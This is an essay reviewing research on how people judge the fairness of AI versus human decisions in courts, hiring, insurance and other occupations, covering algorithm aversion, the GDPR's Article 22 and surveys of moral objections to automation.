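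David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon (2020) investigated that complaint in four laboratory experiments with 798 participants and an experiment with 1,654 people in an organisation. People judged personnel decisions less fair when an algorithm made them than when a human made the same decisions. They assumed that the algorithm used less accurate information because it left out context and qualities that are hard to measure. Being reduced to a number may hurt a person's dignity, but these results suggest that people also worry that the number is wrong. An AI system that can read a manager's comments and an employee's reply gives them less reason for that worry than a formula that counts sales.

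Some early evidence favoured algorithms over humans. Frank Marcinkowski and colleagues (2020) found that the roughly 300 students they surveyed at a German university rated algorithmic admissions decisions as fairer than human ones in both procedure and outcome. Students who suspect selection committees of favouritism might well prefer an algorithm.

Later research on employment mostly confirms the preference for humans. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) combined 53 studies with 24,578 participants. People rated algorithmic decisions lower on justice, fairness and trust, and were less attracted to organisations that used them. These reactions varied with the type of interaction and how much of the decision the algorithm made.

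### The robot-court experiments

Chen and colleagues tested whether better procedure could make up for the absence of a human decision-maker. In September 2020, they gave 1,710 Americans a story about John Smith, who lost a dispute over a $2,500 camera, was refused bail on a drugs charge, or got the maximum sentence for manslaughter. They varied whether John had a hearing and whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, describing both as highly competent. In hearings before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions.

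The decision was also either interpretable or not. An interpretable decision followed a flowchart, so anyone could work out how much each factor counted. This is different from giving John a reason for the result. A second study, in March 2021, repeated the bail story with 5,086 people. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

| Difference in the procedure | First study | Second study |
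|---|---|---|
| A human decides, not an algorithm | +0.466 | +0.578 |
| John has a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| The decision is interpretable | +0.305 | +0.295 |

In the second study, a hearing and an interpretable decision together add 0.582 points to perceived fairness, almost exactly as much as having a human decide. So participants saw no significant difference in fairness between an algorithm that offered both and a human who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". An algorithm that offers both still rates lower than a human who does the same, because these features raise the human's rating too.

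The relevant comparison depends on what the deployer does now. Many refused claimants never get a hearing, so an insurer's AI procedure might seem fairer than its current human one. But a claimant can reply that the insurer could have improved the human procedure instead.

Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that a hearing matters less when an algorithm decides, though their estimates point that way. In the first study, a hearing added 0.47 points when a human decided and 0.13 when an algorithm did. In the second, it added 0.36 and 0.23. Across both studies, the difference is about 0.17 points, on the edge of statistical significance. People may value a hearing somewhat less when an algorithm decides, but they clearly see some worth in it.

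The experiments also suggest why people preferred humans. When Chen and colleagues analysed the second study, beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29.3% of the gap, and beliefs about how thoroughly the decision-maker considered the facts accounted for 27.3%. Beliefs about whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and beliefs about whether John felt able to voice his arguments for only 2%. The analysis assumes that nothing else influenced both these beliefs and the fairness ratings, which nobody can check. If the analysis is roughly right, much of the gap could disappear as people learn that AI is accurate.

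The camera dispute is the closest of the three stories to a refused insurance claim, and it had the lowest ratings, 3.59 for a human arbitrator and 3.24 for an algorithm. Participants rated human bail judges about a point higher than human arbitrators, so the setting made more difference than whether a human or an algorithm decided. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration. A claimant might similarly distrust her insurer's internal procedure, whether a person or an algorithm runs it.

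### Reasons, appeals and human reviewers

If people object to missing hearings and reasons, the limit applies to bad procedures, not to AI. The best evidence for this comes from research on giving reasons. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024), 4,250 people in Germany read about official decisions on daycare places, university admissions and the transfer of refugees, made by either a named official or a fully automated system. Each decision came with no reason, an empty statement that the authority had followed the applicable regulations, the general criteria, or an explanation of the particular case.

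When decisions came without an individual explanation, people rated human decisions at least 0.47 points fairer than automated ones on a 7-point scale. With an explanation, the gap shrank to about 0.2. It nearly disappeared for university admissions but remained clear for daycare places. Explanations may help automated decisions more because they address the suspicion that the program ignored the details of the case. The results also qualify the early German study of admissions, since people in this study rated human admissions decisions as fairer unless the applicant got an individual explanation.

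However, job seekers in a more recent experiment cared more about having a human involved than about any single procedural protection. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between two hiring systems in each of eight pairs. The systems differed in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and which protections they offered. The table shows how much each feature changed the probability that a job seeker chose a system.

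| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision, not AI alone | 27.2 |
| A human reconsiders the application after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| The applicant gets a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

These job seekers did not treat a well-designed automated procedure as equivalent to a person. The appeal and the opt-out together count for slightly more than a human decision-maker, but both lead to a human. The explanation and the audit, which don't require a person to look at anyone's application, add up to only 19.6 points.

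Beliefs about accuracy don't easily explain this preference. Wang and colleagues told participants each system's error rate, and their preference for humans was as strong at 10% wrongful rejections as at 20%, and slightly weaker at 30%. Participants also valued an appeal about as much when errors were more common, although an appeal is more useful when a system makes more mistakes. Wang and colleagues think people may value such protections partly as signs of respect. But the results would look the same if participants doubted that appeals work in systems with many errors.

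Surprisingly little human involvement can satisfy people. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) report two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration with 7,651 participants. When a human reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even minimal review closed the fairness gap between human and AI decisions. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed automated process look legitimate.

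Wang's job seekers were similarly insensitive. They preferred AI that advises a human on every applicant to AI that rejects some applicants and lets a human see only the rest, but by only 3 percentage points.

These results are a problem for the prediction version of the anticipated-betrayal test, which would let a deployer avoid bad feeling by hiring someone to approve the AI's decisions without reading them. The warrant version doesn't permit this, because an applicant who is told that a human decided her case is entitled to assume that the human considered it.

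### Automation as a sign of indifference

People may also draw conclusions about an organisation from its choice to use AI. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a voice chatbot interview 15 university students about their use of AI tools. A researcher then asked the students about the experience. Several brought up job interviews, though the researchers had not mentioned recruitment.

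One student thought bots suit interviews where "you have to stick to the script". But students took automation as a sign of disengagement where they expected care. A second said an AI interview made her think "the company didn't have time to sit down", and a third predicted it would put candidates off the employer. This is roughly what Lind and Tyler's theory predicts, since candidates take the procedure as a sign of what the company thinks of them.

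Zhang and colleagues distinguish such objections from mistakes about how the bot works. The student who associated bots with scripts was mistaken, because this bot generated most of what it said. Better information could correct that belief, but a candidate who knows exactly how the bot works may still think a company interested in her would have sent a person.

The bot also listened poorly. More than a quarter of its turns were only acknowledgments, and students complained that it kept repeating phrases like "wow, that's interesting". It paraphrased what they had said in only 7% of turns and asked them to go deeper in 4.9%. Students who felt that it was listening mentioned the paraphrases. It used a model from mid-2025, and a newer one could probably listen better, but that might do little to change what the decision to use a bot suggests to students.

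Not everyone felt slighted. Five of the 15 were more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody was watching or judging them, and a student who spoke English as a second language liked that the bot never seemed confused. The evidence about hiring consists of a few remarks by students imagining job interviews. The company's alternative to the bot also matters. A company with 2,000 applicants may be choosing between a bot that interviews all of them and a person who interviews ten. The 1,990 applicants the person would not interview might reasonably think the company shows more interest in them by using the bot.

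### Do people have a right to a human decision?

Some legal scholars, including Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), argue that people are entitled to a human decision-maker even if they would be happy with a machine. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson expected arguments based on AI's mistakes to weaken as the technology improved, so they looked for one that would hold even if AI made accurate decisions. They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. A juror who convicts a defendant could one day be a defendant too, which makes the verdict part of how citizens govern themselves. AI can't be a defendant in this sense, however accurate its verdicts are, and they suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

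A critic can object that many human judges will never realistically be in the position of the people they sentence. A defender can answer that the law still applies to those judges, but not to software. The argument is less persuasive for insurance, because a reviewer who refuses a claim isn't governing fellow citizens, even though she could fall ill and need treatment herself. At most, the argument supports human decisions where the state exercises power over people, as with criminal punishment and perhaps welfare benefits.

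Another objection concerns the nature of a hearing. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller held that adjudication gives people a special way to take part in a decision, by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments, and that whatever makes this participation meaningless destroys adjudication. A recent essay in The Nation (2026) makes a version of this objection, claiming that robot judges only compute and do not deliberate. But Fuller's condition can count against people as well as machines. A human reviewer with a quota of refusals doesn't respond to arguments, while an AI system may change its decision when a claimant points out a mistake. If a hearing also requires the listener to understand the claimant as another person would, the case for a human is stronger, but it then depends on a disputed view of what AI is.

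Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* argues that we also want judges to have a conscience, so that they can recognise when a legally correct result is unacceptable and look for another way. For example, a claimant might miss an insurance policy's 90-day deadline because she was in a coma. AI could notice the problem, but she needs someone with the authority to make an exception. She therefore has a reason to want access to a responsible person, though not necessarily to have a person make every first decision. However, exceptions conflict with Leventhal's rule of consistency and create opportunities for favouritism.

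In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq argues that there is no good basis for a general right of this kind and proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. His view depends partly on how badly humans decide, because a right to a human reviewer does little for a claimant whose reviewer is prejudiced. In a passage that Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia quote, Huq writes that judicial discretion has had "dismaying and socially destructive effects".

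People who accept Huq's argument can still support appeals to a human if human reviewers catch errors that the software misses. But Wang and colleagues cite research in which reviewers deferred to the recommendation they were supposed to check, or made the system's decisions less accurate by intervening. If accuracy is the only reason for human review, it could become a reason against human review as AI improves. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument doesn't have that weakness, but it applies to far fewer decisions.

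### Article 22 of the GDPR

European Union law includes a limited right to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A deployer may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. These safeguards largely correspond to voice and correctability.

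The rules are stricter for sensitive data, including health data. A deployer can't base a solely automated decision on such data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. A health insurer therefore can't justify an automated refusal based on medical records by its contract with the claimant alone.

Under EU law, a decision can count as "solely" automated even if a human is involved. European regulators' guidance says that token involvement isn't enough, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated credit score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The law therefore requires more human involvement than people seem to need to feel fairly treated.

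In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The draft is framed around the conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed, rather than a right not to be subject to them. It also specifies that automating a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. These changes would make it easier to automate first decisions, so people would have to rely more on the right to human intervention afterwards. The United Kingdom, which kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, had already relaxed its rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. That Act generally allows significant automated decisions with safeguards, but keeps the tighter restrictions for sensitive data.

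As Wang and colleagues explain, New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias and to tell candidates how to request an alternative process, but employers don't have to grant the request. The job seekers in their study valued an audit less than any other protection. An audit may still do more good than an appeal, because a rejected applicant can't tell from her own case that a system rejects women more often than men.

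### A refused insurance claim

Suppose an insurer's AI system denies coverage for a woman's back surgery because her file contains no record of physiotherapy. She had physiotherapy at another clinic, but the insurer doesn't ask her about it, give a reason for the denial or offer an appeal. She expects nothing from insurers, so she doesn't feel betrayed. The procedure is still unfair to her, because it relies on incomplete information and gives her no way to correct it.

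The obvious remedy is for the insurer to ask her for missing information, tell her the reason for the decision and let her appeal. None of this requires a human to make the first decision. If the system then approves the surgery, she has little to complain about. If the policy doesn't cover the surgery, she at least knows why she was refused and can challenge the insurer's interpretation.

But the insurer could also add features that only look fair. A chatbot might invite her to explain her situation and repeat her points back sympathetically, without passing anything to the system that decides. Another program could write a personal explanation unrelated to the actual grounds for refusal, and a doctor could sign it without reading it. The experiments suggest she would probably think this procedure fairer than a bare refusal. Even the empty statement about regulations in Henning and Langenbach's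 study raised fairness ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points. The robot-court researchers acknowledge that designers could use hearings and false explanations to make AI seem fairer than it is.

These additions may leave the claimant worse off, because someone who thinks the insurer has heard her is less likely to appeal a wrong decision. Asking her how fair the procedure was won't reveal this problem. The insurer, or a regulator, would have to check whether the system's decisions change when claimants supply new facts, and whether the reasons in the letters determined the result. They could also count how often the doctor overrules the system. If the doctor has signed 10,000 refusals and reversed none, either the system is nearly perfect or she isn't reviewing them.

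A sham hearing can also create a betrayal. The claimant expected nothing from the insurer until it asked for her story and said it would take her answers into account. If she believed this and spent an evening writing about her pain, the insurer has broken a commitment it does not make when it refuses her without asking.

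## Algorithm aversion, algorithm appreciation and objections of principle

A hearing, a reason and an appeal may satisfy a claimant who dislikes how her insurer reached its decision, but they won't satisfy someone who thinks a machine should never decide a claim. An objection to using AI for a task is a *performance objection* if it fades when AI does the task better, and a *principle objection* if it remains however well AI does the task. If nearly all opposition were about performance, anticipated betrayal would limit automation only until AI improved.

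Psychologists have mostly studied the related question of when people prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's. *Algorithm aversion* is preferring human judgment even when the algorithm does as well or better. *Algorithm appreciation* is giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. Researchers have found many examples of both.

### Experiments from 2015 to 2019

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants make forecasts, such as predicting how well MBA students would do from their applications. Some participants first watched a statistical model make similar forecasts and saw how far off it was. Everyone then chose whether to tie their bonus to the model's future forecasts or to a human's, usually their own. In one experiment, about two thirds of those who had not seen the model forecast chose it, compared with about a quarter of those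 who had. Even participants who had seen the model beat the human were less likely to choose it. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistake.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a 2018 follow-up by the same researchers, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. That remedy suits a manager with a forecasting tool but doesn't help a claimant, who can't adjust her insurer's automated decisions.

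Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency in 2019. Their participants estimated something, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their estimate. Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

All participants got the same advice, but those who thought it came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 for those who thought it came from other people. A weight of 0.5 means moving halfway towards the advice, as when someone guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 160. People also relied more on an algorithm when forecasting which songs would be popular and who would find whom attractive.

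The two sets of results are compatible. Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm fail and could blend its advice with their own view, whereas Dietvorst's had to commit to one forecaster. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. They also found that national security professionals gave less weight to any advice than ordinary participants did, and were less accurate as a result.

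Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann (2019) studied how trust in algorithms differs between tasks, using four online experiments with more than 1,400 participants and two field studies with more than 56,000. People trusted algorithms less with tasks that seemed subjective, such as recommending a romantic partner, than with tasks that seemed objective, such as analysing data. When the researchers described a task as measurable, it seemed more objective, and people became more willing to leave it to an algorithm.

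Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge (2019) offered business students a free stress assessment. They told some students that a physician would analyse the results and others that a computer would, with the same accuracy. About 40% signed up for the physician and 27% for the computer. Longoni and colleagues traced this reluctance to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will miss what is unusual about a patient.

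Across nine studies, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2018) found that people were averse to machines making life-and-death moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they believed machines can neither fully think nor feel. The aversion persisted even when the decision turned out well. It weakened if the machine only advised a person, but it was hard to remove. Shryock (2025), in *People are skeptical of AI's role in moral decision-making, study finds*, reports later research in which people preferred human moral advisers even when the AI gave identical advice.

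Most of the systems in these early experiments were simple statistical models or fictitious computers. Current chatbots can ask patients about their particular circumstances, so patients had more reason to fear uniqueness neglect in 2018 than they do now.

### Capability and personal treatment

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and six colleagues, tries to reconcile these findings by statistically combining the results of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. In MIT's *How we really judge AI*, Lu says that people appreciate AI when they think both that it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task doesn't call for personal treatment. If either condition isn't met, they are averse to it.

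This fits the older experiments fairly well. Estimating a stranger's weight meets both conditions. Medical diagnosis may meet the first, but many patients want a doctor to consider their particular case. MIT Sloan cites forecasting product sales and dating paintings as examples of tasks for which people tend to prefer AI.

To establish the two conditions, Qin and colleagues had coders, rather than the original participants, rate each study's task for how capable AI seemed and how much personal treatment the task required. The result is a pattern across studies, and something else that varies with those ratings, such as how much is at stake, could explain part of it.

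Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants in two decades of consumer research. On average, they found a slight aversion to AI (d = −0.21). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person rating the AI option would be less favourable than one rating the alternative about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no aversion. They describe the aversion as rapidly changing, dependent on context and often an artefact of how researchers study it. The average is therefore a weak guide to how a particular deployer's customers will react.

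Lu's second condition is more interesting for the anticipated-betrayal test because "personal treatment" can mean two things. A man whose wife has died may want a message that suits him, one that mentions her garden and leaves out religious comfort he would dislike. AI can write such a message, perhaps better than a friend in a hurry. He may also want the message to come from a person who cares about him. The first wish leads to a performance objection, which better software can meet, but the second does not, as Rubin and colleagues' experiments on empathy suggest. Ratings of how much personal treatment a task needs will tend to mix the two wishes.

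### Choosing AI and having it chosen for you

Most of these experiments measured whether people would use an algorithm, but the test is meant for cases where someone else has already made that choice.

| Study | What participants did | Who chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Tied a bonus to a forecast | The participant |
| Logg and colleagues | Revised an estimate after advice | The participant decided how far to follow it |
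| Castelo and colleagues | Rated their trust, or responded to advertisements | The participant |
| Longoni and colleagues | Signed up for a health test, or didn't | The participant |
| Bigman and Gray | Judged whether a machine should decide | Someone else, in an imagined case |

A student who doesn't want a computer to assess her stress can decline, and nobody has let her down. If she signs up for an assessment by a physician and later learns that a computer did it, she has a complaint that the experiment didn't measure.

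People can be averse to using an algorithm without feeling betrayed when someone else uses one on their behalf. An investor may refuse to follow a program's stock tips and not care that his pension fund uses one, provided the returns are good. People can also appreciate an algorithm's advice and still feel betrayed when someone uses it in dealing with them. A man may think AI gives excellent advice on what to write to a grieving friend, follow that advice, and be hurt a year later to receive a message written the same way.

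The meta-analyses have the same limitation. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* sorts outcomes into behaviours and attitudes, but neither category separates a low opinion of AI from resentment of the person who brought it in. *From Tools to Agents*, a meta-analysis of 287 effect sizes from more than 119,000 people, gets somewhat closer by distinguishing AI used as a tool from AI that acts as an agent and makes some decisions of its own. To a claimant, her insurer's system is an agent. But the meta-analysis measures whether people accept AI, and she could accept the system's decision and still think the insurer had broken its word.

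Bigman and Gray's studies are the most relevant, because their participants judged decisions that machines would make about other people. But people can find something wrong without feeling betrayed by it. Someone can, for example, oppose autonomous weapons without ever having trusted the army that uses them.

### Friis and Riley's survey of occupations

*Performance or Principle* (2025), a Harvard Business School working paper by Simon Friis and James Riley, is the largest attempt to separate objections to AI's performance from objections of principle. They surveyed 2,357 American adults, matched to the population by quotas, about 940 occupations. Each participant rated 10 randomly chosen occupations after reading their official titles and descriptions, which gave 23,570 ratings in all.

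For each occupation, participants rated whether AI with its current capabilities should assist workers with their core tasks and whether it should fully automate those tasks. They then answered the same questions about an imagined AI that outperformed humans at a much lower cost. According to the seminar slides by Downes and colleagues, 30.0% of occupations had majority support for automation at current capabilities (95% confidence interval 27.1% to 33.0%), and 58.3% did with the advanced AI (55.1% to 61.5%). *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) reports that support for AI that only assists rose from 94% to nearly 96%.

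Participants also rated seven statements about whether using AI in the occupation was wrong in itself. Friis and Riley averaged these ratings into a *moral repugnance* score from 1 to 7. The term comes from research on transactions such as selling organs, which many people want to forbid even when buyer and seller agree. They classed an occupation as repugnant to automate if the 95% confidence interval of its average score lay entirely above the midpoint of 4, as permissible if it lay entirely below 4, and as ambivalent if it included 4. About 12% of occupations were repugnant to automate. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reproduces scores from both ends of the scale.

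| Most repugnant to automate | Score | Least repugnant to automate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and similar officials | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

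Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance to AI at work is about performance and will fade, while a small group of occupations will stay off-limits. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* lists school psychologist and fraud examiner among the occupations where AI is capable but people reject it. In other occupations, such as cashier and conveyor operator, people would accept more automation than AI can yet deliver.

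The increase from 30% to 58% is good evidence that many objections depend on performance. The 30% figure is probably the most out of date, because it reflects what people in 2025 thought AI could do. The advanced scenario made AI both better and cheaper, so the survey can't show how much of the increase came from lower prices.

The 12% estimate for the protected group depends partly on how many people Friis and Riley asked. They collected 23,570 ratings of 940 occupations, or about 25 per occupation. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, which is plausible on a 7-point scale, the confidence interval would extend about 0.7 points on either side of the average. An occupation with a true average of 4.5 would usually count as ambivalent. With 250 raters per occupation, the intervals would be about a third as wide, and many ambivalent occupations would become either repugnant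 or permissible.

If 58% of occupations have majority support for automation under advanced AI, about 42% do not, so at least 30% of all occupations lack majority support without counting as repugnant. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* mentions nuclear reactor operators, sports medicine physicians and bakers among the jobs for which better technology was not enough to win majority support. Most people probably have no moral principle against automating bakers' work. They may doubt the scenario, or they may be thinking of the bakers' wages.

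### What the betrayal item can show

One of the seven statements on the repugnance scale was that the participant "would feel betrayed" on finding out that AI "was being used in this job". Because this item is part of how the survey measures which jobs people want to protect, the survey can't show that anticipated betrayal is a sign of which jobs those are.

Another item stated that the job "should remain off-limits to machines" however advanced AI becomes. Because the two are averaged, we can't tell from a score which of them people agreed with. Suppose someone gives the highest rating, 7, to six statements about a job, but a 1 to the statement about betrayal because she has no dealings with anyone who does that job. Her score is 43 ÷ 7, or about 6.1, higher than the average for clergy. Someone else gives betrayal a 7 and everything else a 3. His score is about 3.6, on the permissible side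 of the midpoint.

Answers to the seven items are probably correlated, or the researchers would have had little reason to average them. But that wouldn't show that one feeling explains another, because a person who strongly dislikes AI may agree with every negative statement about it. To test whether betrayal predicts the limit, one would have to compare the betrayal item alone with something measured separately, such as support for automating the job when AI is better and cheaper. Friis and Riley collected both, so their data should allow this comparison.

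The item's wording also differs from the anticipated-betrayal test. "Used in this job" covers AI that assists, while the basic test concerns full automation. "Found out" suggests that someone had been hiding the AI. The item also doesn't specify the participant's relation to the worker, so an adult with no children can answer it about childcare and an atheist about clergy, though neither is an affected party.

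People with a stake in the job may see it differently. A parent, for example, knows which parts of a nursery's work depend on someone being fond of her child. The survey also didn't ask people about automating their own occupations, and Riley suspects they will be less comfortable once automation happens and they have more at stake.

Workers' wishes about automation vary a good deal within a job. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) asked people about 844 tasks from their own occupations. Many welcomed automation of some tasks, particularly where it would free time for more valuable work, but attitudes differed sharply between sectors. A priest might gladly have AI arrange the rota for reading lessons, and his parishioners would hardly feel betrayed, but they might if it wrote what he said at a deathbed. A score of 5.91 for "clergy" can't distinguish these tasks. Similarly, file clerks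 score low, but some people might still mind an AI going through the file that contains their adoption papers. Downes and colleagues make the same point when discussing the survey, though they acknowledge that tasks are harder to study on a large scale.

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these problems by asking about possible reasons separately. It surveyed 589 American adults about 100 specific ways of using or treating AI. Each participant saw 12 of them, ticked which of five qualities applied (risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, reducing accountability), and then rated how acceptable each one was from 1 to 7.

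Perceived risk and benefit alone accounted for 69.6% of the differences in average acceptability between uses, and adding the other three qualities raised this to 91.4%. Perceived risk and benefit therefore explain much of public opinion about AI, but other qualities clearly matter too. For uses by organisations, the effects of dishonesty and unnaturalness were especially strong. If 10% of people call one such use dishonest and 40% call another dishonest, and the two are otherwise alike, the statistical model predicts that the second will score about 0.7 points lower on acceptability.

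These percentages describe averages over many people, which are much easier to predict than one person's opinion. Participants may also have ticked "dishonest" because they already disliked a use. To check this, Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to people who accepted a use and people who rejected it when measuring its qualities. The five qualities then predicted 46.6% of the variation, which is far less but still substantial.

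"Dishonest" is the closest of the five to betrayal, though a clinic that openly breaks a promise betrays its patients without being dishonest. The insurer experiment by Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla measured betrayal on its own scale, but only for one company and one decision. A survey of actual patients, claimants and parents about particular tasks, with betrayal recorded separately from approval, would be much more useful to deployers than another ranking of jobs.

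### Objections that benefits don't change

Friis and Riley inferred objections of principle from people's views about an occupation. A team led by the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello asked opponents of AI more directly whether anything would change their minds. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, between 6% and 44% of Americans in representative samples opposed AI, depending on the application. Most of these opponents showed three signs of a moral conviction. They would oppose the application even if its benefits were great and its risks small (*consequence insensitivity*). They thought using it a little was as wrong as using it a lot (*quantity insensitivity*). They also thought it would be wrong even in a country where everyone accepted it (*universalism*).

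Fixed opposition is common among opponents, who are a minority. How common it is also varies by use. An earlier version of the paper covered four applications, and in three of them (AI-generated art, AI companionship and legal AI) most opponents disregarded risks and benefits.

The convictions also predicted behaviour. The team invited participants back, 75 days after one survey and 573 days after another, for a task in which using AI would help them. Those who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used AI 42% less. This is good evidence that people meant their survey answers, though the task again measured whether they would use AI themselves.

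Other findings suggest that these convictions are often about AI in general. A single underlying attitude explained people's answers about different applications better than separate attitudes did, so someone who condemns AI art will probably condemn AI lawyers too. This is a problem for the test, because whether a feeling of betrayal is warranted depends on what a particular deployer owes a particular person. If a patient would feel betrayed by any use of AI, the clinic can learn little about its own conduct from her feeling.

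The finding concerns how people differ from one another. Even a person with a very low opinion of AI can distinguish between tasks and find an AI priest worse than an AI file clerk. In Eriksson and colleagues' survey, differences between uses accounted for 36.7% of the variation in individual judgments. A deployer will meet some customers who object to almost every use of AI. It will also find that almost everyone objects to AI doing certain tasks, and those objections are better evidence of a shared norm.

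In a smaller study, *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) showed 197 participants descriptions of possible AI systems. About half judged five systems that would replace workers, and the rest judged five that would help with their own health. Participants said whether each system should be developed and whether they would use it, then wrote down their reasons. The table shows the average answers, converted to percentages, of the 100 people who judged the worker-replacing systems.

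| AI system | Should be developed | Would use it |
|---|---|---|
| IT support specialist | 83% | 89% |
| Telemarketer | 63% | 46% |
| Interviewer for government benefits | 58% | 61% |
| Lawyer | 52% | 56% |
| Elementary school teacher | 38% | 43% |

The two columns show that general approval is a poor guide to what people want for themselves. At least 17 of the 100 participants approved of developing an AI telemarketer but would not use it. The telemarketer is the only one of the five systems that normally contacts people without being asked, so "using" it means being contacted by it. Conversely, at least five people would use an AI teacher even though they thought nobody should develop one.

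Mun and colleagues used an AI model to sort the written reasons into *cost-benefit* reasons, about expected results, and *rule-based* reasons, about whether the act is right in itself. They checked the model against 100 answers sorted by people. Cost-benefit reasons appeared in 91% of answers about IT support. Rule-based reasons were most common for the teacher (30%) and the lawyer (22%), the two systems with the least support for development. One participant wrote of the teacher that "a human touch is 100% necessary". The published version, *Why (Not) Use AI?*, used a different model and again found that rule-based reasons were more common when people rejected a system. It also found more agreement when people reasoned in the same way.

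Mun and colleagues also asked all participants what would change their minds, and hardly anyone answered that nothing would. This seems to contradict the moralization studies, but the questions were very different. Oldemburgo de Mello's participants could agree with a statement that benefits were irrelevant. Mun's had to complete a sentence such as "should be developed if", so they almost had to name a condition. The moralization studies may therefore overstate how fixed people's views are, and Mun's study may understate it.

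Some of the conditions they gave concern AI's effects on society, an objection distinct from those about performance or principle. For the worker-replacing systems, people mentioned these effects in 50.6% of answers, slightly more often than how well the system worked (46.4%). One participant would turn against an AI lawyer if it put too many human lawyers out of work. This worry is about consequences, but it grows as AI improves, because a better and cheaper AI lawyer replaces more people. It would explain why so many occupations in Friis and Riley's survey lacked majority support under advanced AI without being morally repugnant. It has little to do with betrayal, at least for the client. The lawyers may feel betrayed by their firm, but then they are the affected parties and their complaint is about their jobs.

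### Principle or prejudice

An objection that holds regardless of the benefits could be either a principle that deserves respect or a prejudice, and a survey will often record both the same way. For example, a man who refuses to let a woman operate on him may well tell a pollster that no evidence of her skill would change his mind.

There is a fairly strong case for being suspicious of objections of principle. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that people who moralize AI usually justify their opposition in practical terms, although most opponents report that practical facts wouldn't change their minds. Another version of the paper takes this to mean that intuition comes first and guides later reasoning. If so, a deployer who answers every stated concern will persuade few people. In Eriksson and colleagues' survey, calling an organisation's use of AI "unnatural" counted against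 it at least as much as calling it dishonest. Critics once called test-tube babies unnatural too, and the word expresses discomfort without identifying anyone who is wronged.

The objections may also protect some people at the expense of others. Friis and Riley found that occupations whose automation the public resists tend to pay more and employ disproportionately many white workers and women. They warn that resistance could therefore reinforce economic and racial inequality, while partly reducing inequality between men and women. This doesn't show that the objections are insincere. Childcare workers, for example, have the second-highest score in the table but are among the worst-paid people in it. But public feeling alone doesn't justify a limit that protects judges and not switchboard operators.

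On the other side, refusing to trade something away for benefits is part of having a principle. Someone who would sell her vote for a high enough price doesn't have a principle against selling votes, and few people think opponents of vote-selling are irrational because they would refuse any price. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) accepts that a fixed moral objection to AI could be reasonable, but questions whether it is, given the evidence on AI and on moralization.

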